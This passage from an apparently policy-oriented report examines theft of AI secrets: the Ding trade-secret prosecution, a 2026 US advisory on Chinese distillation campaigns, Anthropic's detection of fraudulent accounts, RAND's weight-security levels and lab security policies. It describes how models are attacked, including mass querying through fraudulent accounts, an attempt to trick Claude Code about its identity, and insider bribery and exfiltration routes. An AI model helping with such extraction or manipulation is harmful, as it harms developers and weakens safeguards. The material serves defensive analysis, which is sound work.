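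But the acquittal was also partly due to how the prosecutors built their case. Fondo said they could have solved the problem at trial with "a few sentences" about Ding's intentions when he downloaded the files in December. If they had charged those downloads as a separate theft, much of the evidence about state customers would have come before the crime, and the result might have been different. The ruling leaves open whether Ding hoped to serve state bodies by the end of 2023. Even if he did, he would have been an entrepreneur looking for government business. Prosecutors did not allege that a Chinese intelligence service had recruited him or told him what to take.

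### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. They agree on the rest of the sentence, so one figure probably has an extra or missing zero. Either amount is at most a tenth of the $250,000 the law allows for a single count of theft.

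The prison term was also light, at about a tenth of the maximum for one of Ding's seven remaining counts. In November 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles gave another engineer 46 months for stealing trade secrets about detecting nuclear missiles and planning to send them to China, according to Law360's *USA v. Gong*. The two cases are not close equivalents, because military technology is more obviously dangerous. Still, Ding did not receive the very long sentence that some may have expected the courts to use to deter theft from AI companies.

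Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, although the standard is demanding. A higher court could therefore still overturn either the conviction or the acquittal.

The US government then turned to Ding's investors. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that lets it penalise foreigners involved in significant thefts of trade secrets. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan; the venture capital firm that runs MiraclePlus; two of its funds; and a company that one of the funds owns. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from the theft, and that MiraclePlus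 had given it financial or other support. It listed the other three because of ownership or control links to MiraclePlus.

These measures could seriously harm the investors. For example, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, blocks the two funds' property and forbids transactions with them, except imports of goods. It also bars Americans from buying significant amounts of the funds' shares or debt, and stops payments and currency dealings that fall under US jurisdiction.

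In January the Justice Department said that Ding stole for the benefit of the People's Republic of China, but in October the State Department said he stole for his own benefit and that of Chinese technology companies, which is close to what Chhabria had found. The sanctions did not require proof that the Chinese government was involved. The United States had first used the same law earlier that year, against a Russian national, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies, in a case about trade secrets stolen from an American firm (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026).

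Sanctions are an easier response to commercial theft than an espionage trial, but weaker evidence of what happened. A jury convicted Ding after his lawyers had challenged the government's case at trial, but no jury has considered whether MiraclePlus, which backed him, knew he had taken Google's files.

### Other prosecutions

Three older cases that resemble Ding's involved Apple's attempt to build a self-driving car. The project relied on AI but was very different from a frontier lab's work. Prosecutors charged Xiaolang Zhang in 2018, Jizhong Chen in 2019 and Weibao Wang in 2023 with stealing trade secrets from the project. All three were Apple employees with authorised access. Zhang had told Apple he was leaving to work for XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, and FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport before he could fly to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022. Prosecutors said Chen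 had applied for a job with a Chinese competitor. They said Wang flew to China on the night after agents searched his home in 2018, so he was already abroad when they announced the charges five years later.

None of the three was charged with economic espionage. In each case, prosecutors described an engineer who wanted to take valuable work to a Chinese company. That is also the part of the case against Ding that survived.

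Prosecutors had more reason to allege a state connection in a case against Pangang Group, because China's government owns the company. The case did not involve AI, but the same US attorney's office in Northern California handled it. On 13 July 2026, after 15 years, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charges against Pangang and three subsidiaries and cannot bring them again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Less than six weeks later, Chhabria acquitted Ding of the same offence. The two outcomes show how hard it can be to obtain a lasting espionage conviction, whether the defendant is an individual with private ambitions or a Chinese state-owned company.

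More recent enforcement has often concerned hardware. The Next Web mentions an American case against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and a Taiwanese investigation of an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling. Such cases can show that people are trying to evade export controls, but not whether a lab can protect its models or methods, since smuggled chips contain neither.

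Prosecutors have also charged people from countries other than China. In February 2026 they charged Iranian defendants with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. In October they charged a Saudi engineer with bugging OpenAI, and he has pleaded not guilty. A hidden microphone would be of little use for stealing weights, but it could record conversations about research plans and training methods. If prosecutors prove the OpenAI case, it will be closer than Ding's to the loss of algorithmic secrets that Aschenbrenner feared, but it will not be evidence about Chinese espionage.

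### Thefts that never reach a court

A theft can become a criminal case only if the company notices it and tells the authorities, who must then find a suspect they can arrest and evidence they are willing to present in public. Ding made this unusually easy with three mistakes that a trained spy would try to avoid. He uploaded files from China under his own name, appeared on a stage in Beijing as the head of a rival company and was still in California when the FBI came.

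Other incidents never reached trial. OpenAI never reported its 2023 break-in to the FBI, so the bureau had no report from the company to investigate. Prosecutors indicted Wang, but Wang's departure left them with no defendant to try. Hackers who work for a state and never leave its territory are even harder to bring to court. If American intelligence identified them, a public trial might reveal how, and the government could reasonably prefer to keep the identification secret.

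The small number of convictions is therefore very weak evidence of how often the Chinese state steals from AI companies. Such thefts may be rare, or the people who commit them may be competent and out of reach. The court cases neither confirm nor refute the claim Gladstone heard from insiders, that states regularly steal the weights of leading models. Prosecutors did not prove in any of these cases that anyone had stolen a frontier model's weights.

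The criminal cases may also be biased in the other direction, exaggerating China's share of the thefts. If Chhabria was right to suspect that prosecutors pursued Ding because of the Chinese connection, similar thefts for American or European competitors may be more likely to end in a civil lawsuit or a quiet dismissal.

The convictions establish that employees with ordinary access took confidential AI work from two of the richest technology companies in the world, and that one employee did so for almost a year before his employer noticed. The trials did not examine what safety researchers or their funders had done about insider theft, and no defendant's opportunity to steal depended on anyone's hopes for talks with Beijing.

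## What China is known to have extracted

Outside the courts, most of the evidence about what Chinese companies have taken from American labs concerns distillation. The US government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released on 8 September.

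### The September 2026 advisory

The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets were versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. They also consider DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data.

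Some of the allegations are specific. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and StepFun drew on nine Claude and GPT models to improve its own models' coding ability. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. The companies bought access through resellers to get around regional restrictions.

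The agencies say all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't give their reasons where they make that judgement. The government could also have been aware without being involved, since it could have learned of distillation accusations from the news. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, White House adviser David Sacks said publicly, when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, that there was "substantial evidence" the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

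The advisory is more useful as a warning than as proof. ExecutiveGov notes that the advisory describes signs an organisation can use to tell that someone is distilling its models. But in their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and abilities each company was after without explaining how they traced the requests.

Some of the entries are also odd. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Yet Anthropic released Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, a month after R1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, after the stated period. Only some of the older GPT models could have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, which would explain most of the list. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. The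 labs' own reports support the general accusation, but these oddities are a reason not to rely on every detail.

Beijing rejected the whole account. According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. She also called for more cooperation on AI, which President Trump and President Xi were due to discuss a few weeks later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to reporters. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that neither the ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, the companies had answered any specific allegation. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated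 distillation attacks* that by 18 September Beijing was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain China's AI industry.

In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for Kimi K3, several independent AI experts said nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Seven weeks later the agencies named the American model they thought Moonshot had used, but still didn't show their evidence. Both sides may be right, since a company can combine new engineering with training data taken from another company's model.

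### What the labs reported

The three leading American labs had made their own accusations in February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, saying DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work and had adopted "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection. The Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the memo, said OpenAI had begun raising the problem privately soon after R1 came out. OpenAI had linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees, who used intermediaries to hide the source of their requests. Its attempts to block them had not ended the problem, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

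Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's memo. Google had tracked more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose and copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said its systems had countered them automatically (ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*). Toner told the Senate that Chinese firms were behind the distillation all three labs had detected.

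Anthropic gave the most detail, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for just over 150,000, or less than 1 per cent.

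Unlike the agencies, Anthropic explained how it had identified the companies. It compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check the records, but several independent kinds of evidence are much stronger than one suspicious address.

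MiniMax concentrated on Claude's coding and use of software tools, whereas DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide the training of its own model. DeepSeek also asked for acceptable ways to answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably teaching its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

In June, Anthropic told two senators about a larger campaign, in which operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond. This campaign came after the distillation that the agencies attribute to Alibaba, which they date to late 2025. Each account averaged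 about 26 exchanges per day, no more than an ordinary office worker might have, so Anthropic could find the campaign only by noticing what thousands of accounts had in common.

These numbers show that distillation happened on a large scale, but they don't measure how much the Chinese companies gained from it. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, and that this strengthens the case for restricting chip exports. Anthropic had long supported those restrictions, and all three labs compete with the companies they accused. Toner agrees that the evidence of distillation is strong, but she doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. As Just Security concedes, the benefit is hard to measure from outside, and it probably depends on how well a company can use the data.

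DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a late stage of training that used about 800,000 examples. By that rough measure, millions of good answers could matter a great deal at that stage, even though they are a tiny amount compared with the trillions of words in a model's initial training.

### Spies and stolen weights

Publicly known attempts by Chinese hackers to break into the labs are much rarer. OpenAI disclosed one in October 2024. A group known as SweetSpecter, which OpenAI believed to be based in China, had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed malicious software to employees. OpenAI said its security systems had stopped the emails sent to work addresses. These phishing emails, which Harris and Harris cite, show that Chinese hackers were interested in the staff of a frontier lab, but their failure is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have handled a better-resourced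 attempt.

Officials have warned of much more. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that spies were targeting AI labs and that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In November, the Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal and CNN, described a US intelligence view that Beijing was mobilising government agencies, companies and ordinary citizens to steal AI and chip technology. It also reported a European agency's estimate that China's intelligence and security services employ about 600,000 people.

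This second-hand account should be read with some care, because it states that Chinese government hackers outnumber the entire American cybersecurity workforce by 50 to one, which would mean tens of millions of hackers. Christopher Wray, when he ran the FBI, had compared them only with the bureau's own cyber staff. The account's examples involving AI companies are also familiar: Ding's theft from Google, the White House's accusation in April and Anthropic's disclosure in February. A newer kind of example is the case of a US resident in Oregon who was recruited by Chinese intelligence in 2021 and later said he had not been free to refuse. His case supports Mahmood's worry about coercion, but his task was to photograph a naval base, not to spy on an AI company.

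By early December 2026, no public evidence had confirmed that any state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Toner's examples of AI trade secrets already stolen were the details copied from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023, Ding's files and four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the labs. Hackers broke into Mercor in the spring of 2026, and much of what they took could probably help someone train an advanced model. Toner didn't identify the hackers as Chinese. The case suggests that a thief may find it easier to attack a lab's supplier than the lab itself.

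Alibaba and MiniMax probably didn't have Claude's weights, judging by the scale of distillation. A company that had them could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, with no need for 25,000 fraudulent accounts. This is better evidence than the absence of a public case of theft, which proves little, and it makes Andreessen's picture of nightly downloads harder to believe. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model to itself, and a Chinese company short of chips might find it cheaper to use Anthropic's chips.

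Beijing may also have had little reason to steal a model until recently. Lohn argues that American companies are competing to build the most capable AI at any cost, while Chinese companies mainly want cheap models that are good enough to spread around the world. Distilling a product already on sale may be enough for that. He thinks the incentive to steal is growing now that the best models give an advantage in hacking.

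### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs' key breakthroughs on the way to AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. The clearest candidate for such a breakthrough since then is the method for training models to reason at length before answering. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the approaches that work. This let labs improve their models without finding more human text. Aschenbrenner had expected Chinese labs to get stuck for lack of such text.

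| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 2024 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 2024 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 |

DeepSeek followed OpenAI with a preview after about ten weeks and with a full model, R1, after four months. R1 came seven months after Aschenbrenner's essay, before the period he named had begun. He was right that the United States would not keep the breakthrough to itself, and if anything he underestimated how fast it would spread. The timing does not show whether it leaked.

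DeepSeek could have worked out much of the method on its own. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the reinforcement learning technique it later used for R1. When R1 came out, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is strong evidence because OpenAI was the likely victim of any theft and was starting to complain about distillation at the time.

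Published information also helped. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret but announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more time to think. This told competitors that the approach worked and was worth funding. Google and Anthropic released reasoning models three and five months after OpenAI, so DeepSeek's pace was normal for a strong competitor. The comparison is imperfect because American labs hire each other's researchers and may learn secrets that way.

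Distillation may have contributed to R1, but it explains the breakthrough less convincingly. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's commercial service in 2024. The agencies say DeepSeek used distilled data for R1, but they do not list o1 among the models DeepSeek distilled, and OpenAI showed customers only a summary of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek could have learned a lot from the answers of older GPT models, but those answers would not have shown it how to train a reasoning model.

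The case is stronger for later models. MiniMax's rush to query a new version of Claude suggests that it had built its work around American releases. A company that works this way will always be somewhat behind, because it can't distil a model until it has access to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presumably meant this when he said, on the day the agencies published their advisory, that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us".

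A Chinese lab using an American method before any American company had revealed it would be good evidence of espionage, but no such case has become public. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI could have given someone an early look at its research, but nothing public connects the stolen details to a Chinese lab. Espionage could still have saved Chinese researchers some time or a few failed approaches, which would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

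The length of the gap doesn't settle how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to Just Security, and that period begins before the earliest campaigns the agencies describe. If the lag was already short then, large-scale distillation can't fully explain it. But the average could hide a change in the lag, and American labs may have moved faster in the later years, in which case Chinese labs had to improve faster to stay seven months behind.

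The public evidence suggests that DeepSeek built R1 mainly from its own work and published research, with some help from distillation. Later Chinese models probably relied more on distillation. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a leak remains unconfirmed, and it is hard to see what could refute it. But the history of R1 weakens his argument that secrecy would preserve a long American lead, because better security at OpenAI would not have stopped DeepSeek from using its own published technique.

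### Why distillation fits the charge poorly

The critics complained about spies, whereas distillation uses answers that a lab sells to its customers. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google's threat researchers describe it as something a person does with "legitimate access". The fraudulent accounts broke the labs' rules, but their users saw what any paying customer could see. A lab that protected its weights perfectly, at RAND's SL5, would be just as exposed to distillation.

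Stopping distillation falls mainly to the people who screen customers, rather than those who guard servers. Toner warns that stricter checks would probably also flag legitimate users and make the products harder to buy. Martindale notes that distillers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Even flawless screening would not stop this, because those distillers would need no account of their own.

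The law also treats the two problems differently. The White House and several members of Congress call distillation theft, but Toner describes it as a breach of the labs' terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Lohn told a congressional commission that it was uncertain whether the laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covered it. Just Security considers the hacking law the most promising, since the Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions. It also acknowledges the counterargument that the American labs trained their own models on material taken from the internet without permission.

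Distillation supports a weaker version of the critics' case. It shows that Chinese companies want what the labs have and will go to considerable trouble and expense to get it, so they might well accept stolen weights if offered them.

Distillation is poor evidence that the safety community ignored Chinese espionage for the sake of talks with Beijing. Anthropic, whose founders were worried about catastrophic risk, does not sell Claude in China. It published the most detailed accusations against Chinese labs and used them to argue for tighter export controls. Those controls would also hold back its competitors, so its conduct reflects commercial interest as much as fear of AI, but neither motive gave it a reason to play down what the Chinese companies were doing.

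## How well the labs are defended

A lab can protect its weights and research notes through its own precautions, whereas it can limit distillation only by watching its customers. Outsiders can rarely inspect those precautions, so they compare what a company has promised or disclosed with what experts think it needs. Most of these comparisons use the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024, a few days before Aschenbrenner's essays appeared.

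### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more used to work at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The researchers asked them how to protect a lab but did not inspect or grade any company, so the report can't by itself show that a particular lab is insecure.

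The researchers compiled 38 ways of stealing model weights. They included a method if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remained secret. The methods range from stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to tampering with suppliers, recruiting staff and armed break-ins.

Some of the methods are cheap. For $180, anyone can buy a USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners once installed devices that recorded what staff typed at the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. That is a rough precedent for Andreessen's guess about bribed cleaners, though it didn't happen at an AI lab.

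The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. The scores are rounded summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Eight methods looked feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could easily overlook them.

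Finally, the researchers assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, so a lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee or through a forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

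### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

At SL3, a lab keeps its weights in a few places and stops even authorised staff from reading them directly. Researchers work through restricted software, and only about 20 people can copy the weights. At SL4, the lab no longer relies on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most sensitive points. For example, the cables physically limit how fast data can leave, and the hardware prevents intruders from editing the security logs. The security team can also veto product decisions that would make theft easier.

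At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that can run the model but cannot release its weights. Armed guards protect the site.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate machines with hardware limits on outgoing data | An isolated network, or sealed devices |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
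| Security staff | Two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger | About 100, at least ten of them with experience of state-level attacks | The same, plus a team that looks for unknown software flaws |
| Outside testers | An elite team with staff logins and access to the code | A team that has dealt with foreign intelligence services | The same |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. States often know of software flaws that nobody else has found, which is why the number of layers doubles at each step. Going by the staffing figures, the few dozen security staff Anthropic had in early 2024 may have been enough for SL3, but they were well short of SL4.

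The sealed devices did not exist in 2024. Organisations already keep their most important cryptographic keys in small tamper-resistant machines called hardware security modules. SL5 would need a similar device that could run an entire AI model, and RAND's researchers knew of none. Nobody had settled how to copy a model from one device to another, or how engineers could keep training it without being able to extract the weights. The researchers had deliberately left out measures that required new scientific discoveries, so the remaining work was engineering that would take money and time.

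Some SL4 measures were also hard to obtain. The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. SL4 also required a lab to have all its hardware audited, and AI chips and network cards were a particularly large gap. A critic who blames a lab for missing SL4 in 2024 should therefore name the available measures it failed to take.

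The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's highest-priority operation. If the second group is right, the strongest form of the claim that the labs are insecure will remain true however much they spend.

### A bribed researcher at three levels

The experts estimate the chance that bribery, such as paying a researcher to copy a model, would help an attacker steal from a lab with SL1 defences. They put it at no more than 20 per cent for an amateur or a lone professional, 60 to 80 per cent for a crime syndicate or a routine state operation, and over 80 per cent for a state's top-priority operation. The estimates cover any bribe that helps the theft along, even if the attacker doesn't get the whole model.

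The researcher might not know who was paying. RAND points out that recruiters can hide their identity and adapt their story to the target's beliefs. They could tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that the theft will slow it down. Worrying about catastrophic risk therefore doesn't protect a researcher from recruitment.

At SL3, the lab runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. The researcher can't simply open the file. RAND suggests, for example, letting researchers run their own code on the weights but take out only one gigabyte of results a month. RAND also advises labs to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of a model's full size, because compressed copies still work well. For a one-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, which would take the bribed researcher about eight years to remove.

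But up to 50 accounts could each have the same monthly allowance. An intelligence service that controlled all of them would need only two months, if nobody noticed. SL3 is therefore much better at stopping one corrupt employee than at stopping a state that combines an employee with hackers.

At SL4, the hardware limits everyone's combined output, and RAND suggests a limit of about 5 per cent of the model's size per year. At that rate, fifty accounts would need two years to take the same 100 gigabytes. The researcher could not bring a phone near the machines, and any change to the code that controls access would wait at least a day so that colleagues could spot it. The lab would also monitor people with direct access through a programme as strict as the one for Americans who handle nuclear weapons.

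At SL5, no researcher is ever alone with the system, and several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network. If the model is in a sealed device, no command can release the weights. A spy would have to corrupt several people at once or defeat the hardware. A spy whose bribe fails may turn to threats, so the lab also provides security guards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material.

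None of these barriers would stop the researcher from describing a training method over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes of attack on methods. RAND says in its 2026 report that the measures at the lower security levels are close to industry practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. This is a cautious guess that doesn't cover the levels meant to stop states.

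### What Anthropic promised

Most leading AI companies now promise to protect their models' weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' frontier safety policies, which are published commitments to add safeguards as models become more capable. Weight security is one of the elements they share. The twelve companies include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, so such a promise does not distinguish the safety-focused labs. The policies differ in how strong the promised security is and which attackers it covers.

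Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. On 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it activated a stricter security standard, ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could. Anthropic said the standard involved more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Both resemble measures that RAND recommends for SL3 or SL4.

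The standard covers attacks by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes state-backed attackers who single out Anthropic, and employees whom a state has recruited. Meeting it would therefore not refute the claim that the labs are insecure. Anthropic reasoned that the model would add little to these attackers' ability to do harm. That makes sense if the danger is that the model helps someone build a biological weapon, since a major state does not need that help. The argument does not address Aschenbrenner's fear that China would use a stolen model to catch up.

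Eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic had also excluded what it calls sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, accused the company of quietly weakening its requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. Anthropic considered the change minor. Greenblatt replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get such access, and that it might be a large share of them.

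His criticism is fair. The bribed researcher in the example above would probably count as a sophisticated insider, and RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders, so a lab can meet Anthropic's amended standard without reaching SL3. The episode supports the claim that a safety-focused company compromised on security, but the person who objected publicly was a safety researcher.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to holding back a model if it could not provide the required safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plans for stronger security include research into unconventional ways to protect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic describes these plans as public goals, not hard commitments, and says it will report its progress on them.

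Anthropic explained the change partly by citing RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. That is reasonable, but the finding gives a company no reason to delay SL4. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is the commercial logic that Aschenbrenner in 2024 blamed for weak security, and Anthropic used it even though its founders wanted to set a better example.

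### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with its own security scale from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner pointed out a few weeks later that the company put its security at level 0. That level stood for normal industry practice, so Google still had some defences. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security of any AI lab, thanks to Google's infrastructure. If so, Google was at least candid, and its rating showed how far normal practice was from stopping a state.

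That rating is no longer a guide to Google's security. In February 2025 Google dropped its own scale and adopted RAND's levels as targets. It recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Version 3.0, from September 2025, kept these targets. They describe what Google thinks developers should do once a model reaches a given ability, not the level Google itself has reached.

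The SL2 target is less demanding than Anthropic's standard for similar dangers. The SL4 target is closer to the critics' main concern, since Aschenbrenner worried most about China stealing an automated AI researcher. But a state that understood what such a model could do would probably make stealing it a top priority, and SL4 is not meant to withstand a top-priority operation.

OpenAI made its security much stricter from 2025. The Financial Times reported that July that the company had sped up its efforts after DeepSeek's releases in January. It kept much of its most valuable technology on computers with no outside connection, used fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms, and blocked internet connections that had not been specifically approved. It had also begun limiting who could know about secret projects. During o1's development, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to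 the project before discussing it in a shared office.

Aschenbrenner had asked for precautions like these, including the compartmentalisation he admired at trading firms. OpenAI had already appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board in June 2024. The newspaper's report suggests that a Chinese competitor's success did more to change the company's behaviour than the memo Aschenbrenner had sent to its directors in 2023. The accounts of OpenAI that Gladstone collected from former staff are therefore a poor guide to its security today. But no outside assessment has shown how well the new measures would protect against an attack by a state.

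OpenAI's policy, revised in April 2025, lists types of control such as access management and independent audits. It doesn't set a target on RAND's scale, so it's difficult to say whether OpenAI is promising more or less than Google DeepMind.

### Do the safety-focused labs do better?

If labs founded on safety concerns protect their secrets no better than their competitors, the neglect claim becomes more plausible. Independent ratings offer some help in comparing them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies on how they identify, analyse and respond to risks, and on who is responsible for managing them. It counts information security as one part of the response. The Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, has a panel of experts grade companies in six areas, none of which is information security, and averages the results.

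| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

Anthropic came first in both ratings, narrowly ahead of OpenAI. The ratings rely mainly on what companies publish and what they tell the raters, so a company with strong defences and few publications would do badly. Google DeepMind's low score from SaferAI illustrates this problem, because Google has far more experience than Anthropic of defending itself against state hackers. The raters are themselves part of the AI safety community and may favour companies that share their outlook. But they gave every company poor marks, which suggests that they are not simply being lenient towards those companies.

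Estimates of actual security are rougher still. The 2026 newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is too low to stop better-resourced attackers. In early 2024, Ladish guessed they were between SL2 and SL3. If both are right, the labs improved by less than one level in two years, while their models became far more valuable to steal. Neither estimate separates the safety-focused labs from the rest.

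Labs can also be compared by their known leaks. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The models belonged to Meta, in 2023, and the French developer Mistral, in early 2024. Neither company began as a safety project. But Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with customers, so the leaks are better evidence about the decision to share the weights than about the companies' own defences. Both companies also release many of their models for anyone to download, and those models don't need to be protected from theft.

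In August 2025, xAI said its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. That would put xAI near SL3, as the leading labs are estimated to be, but the company published no test results to support this.

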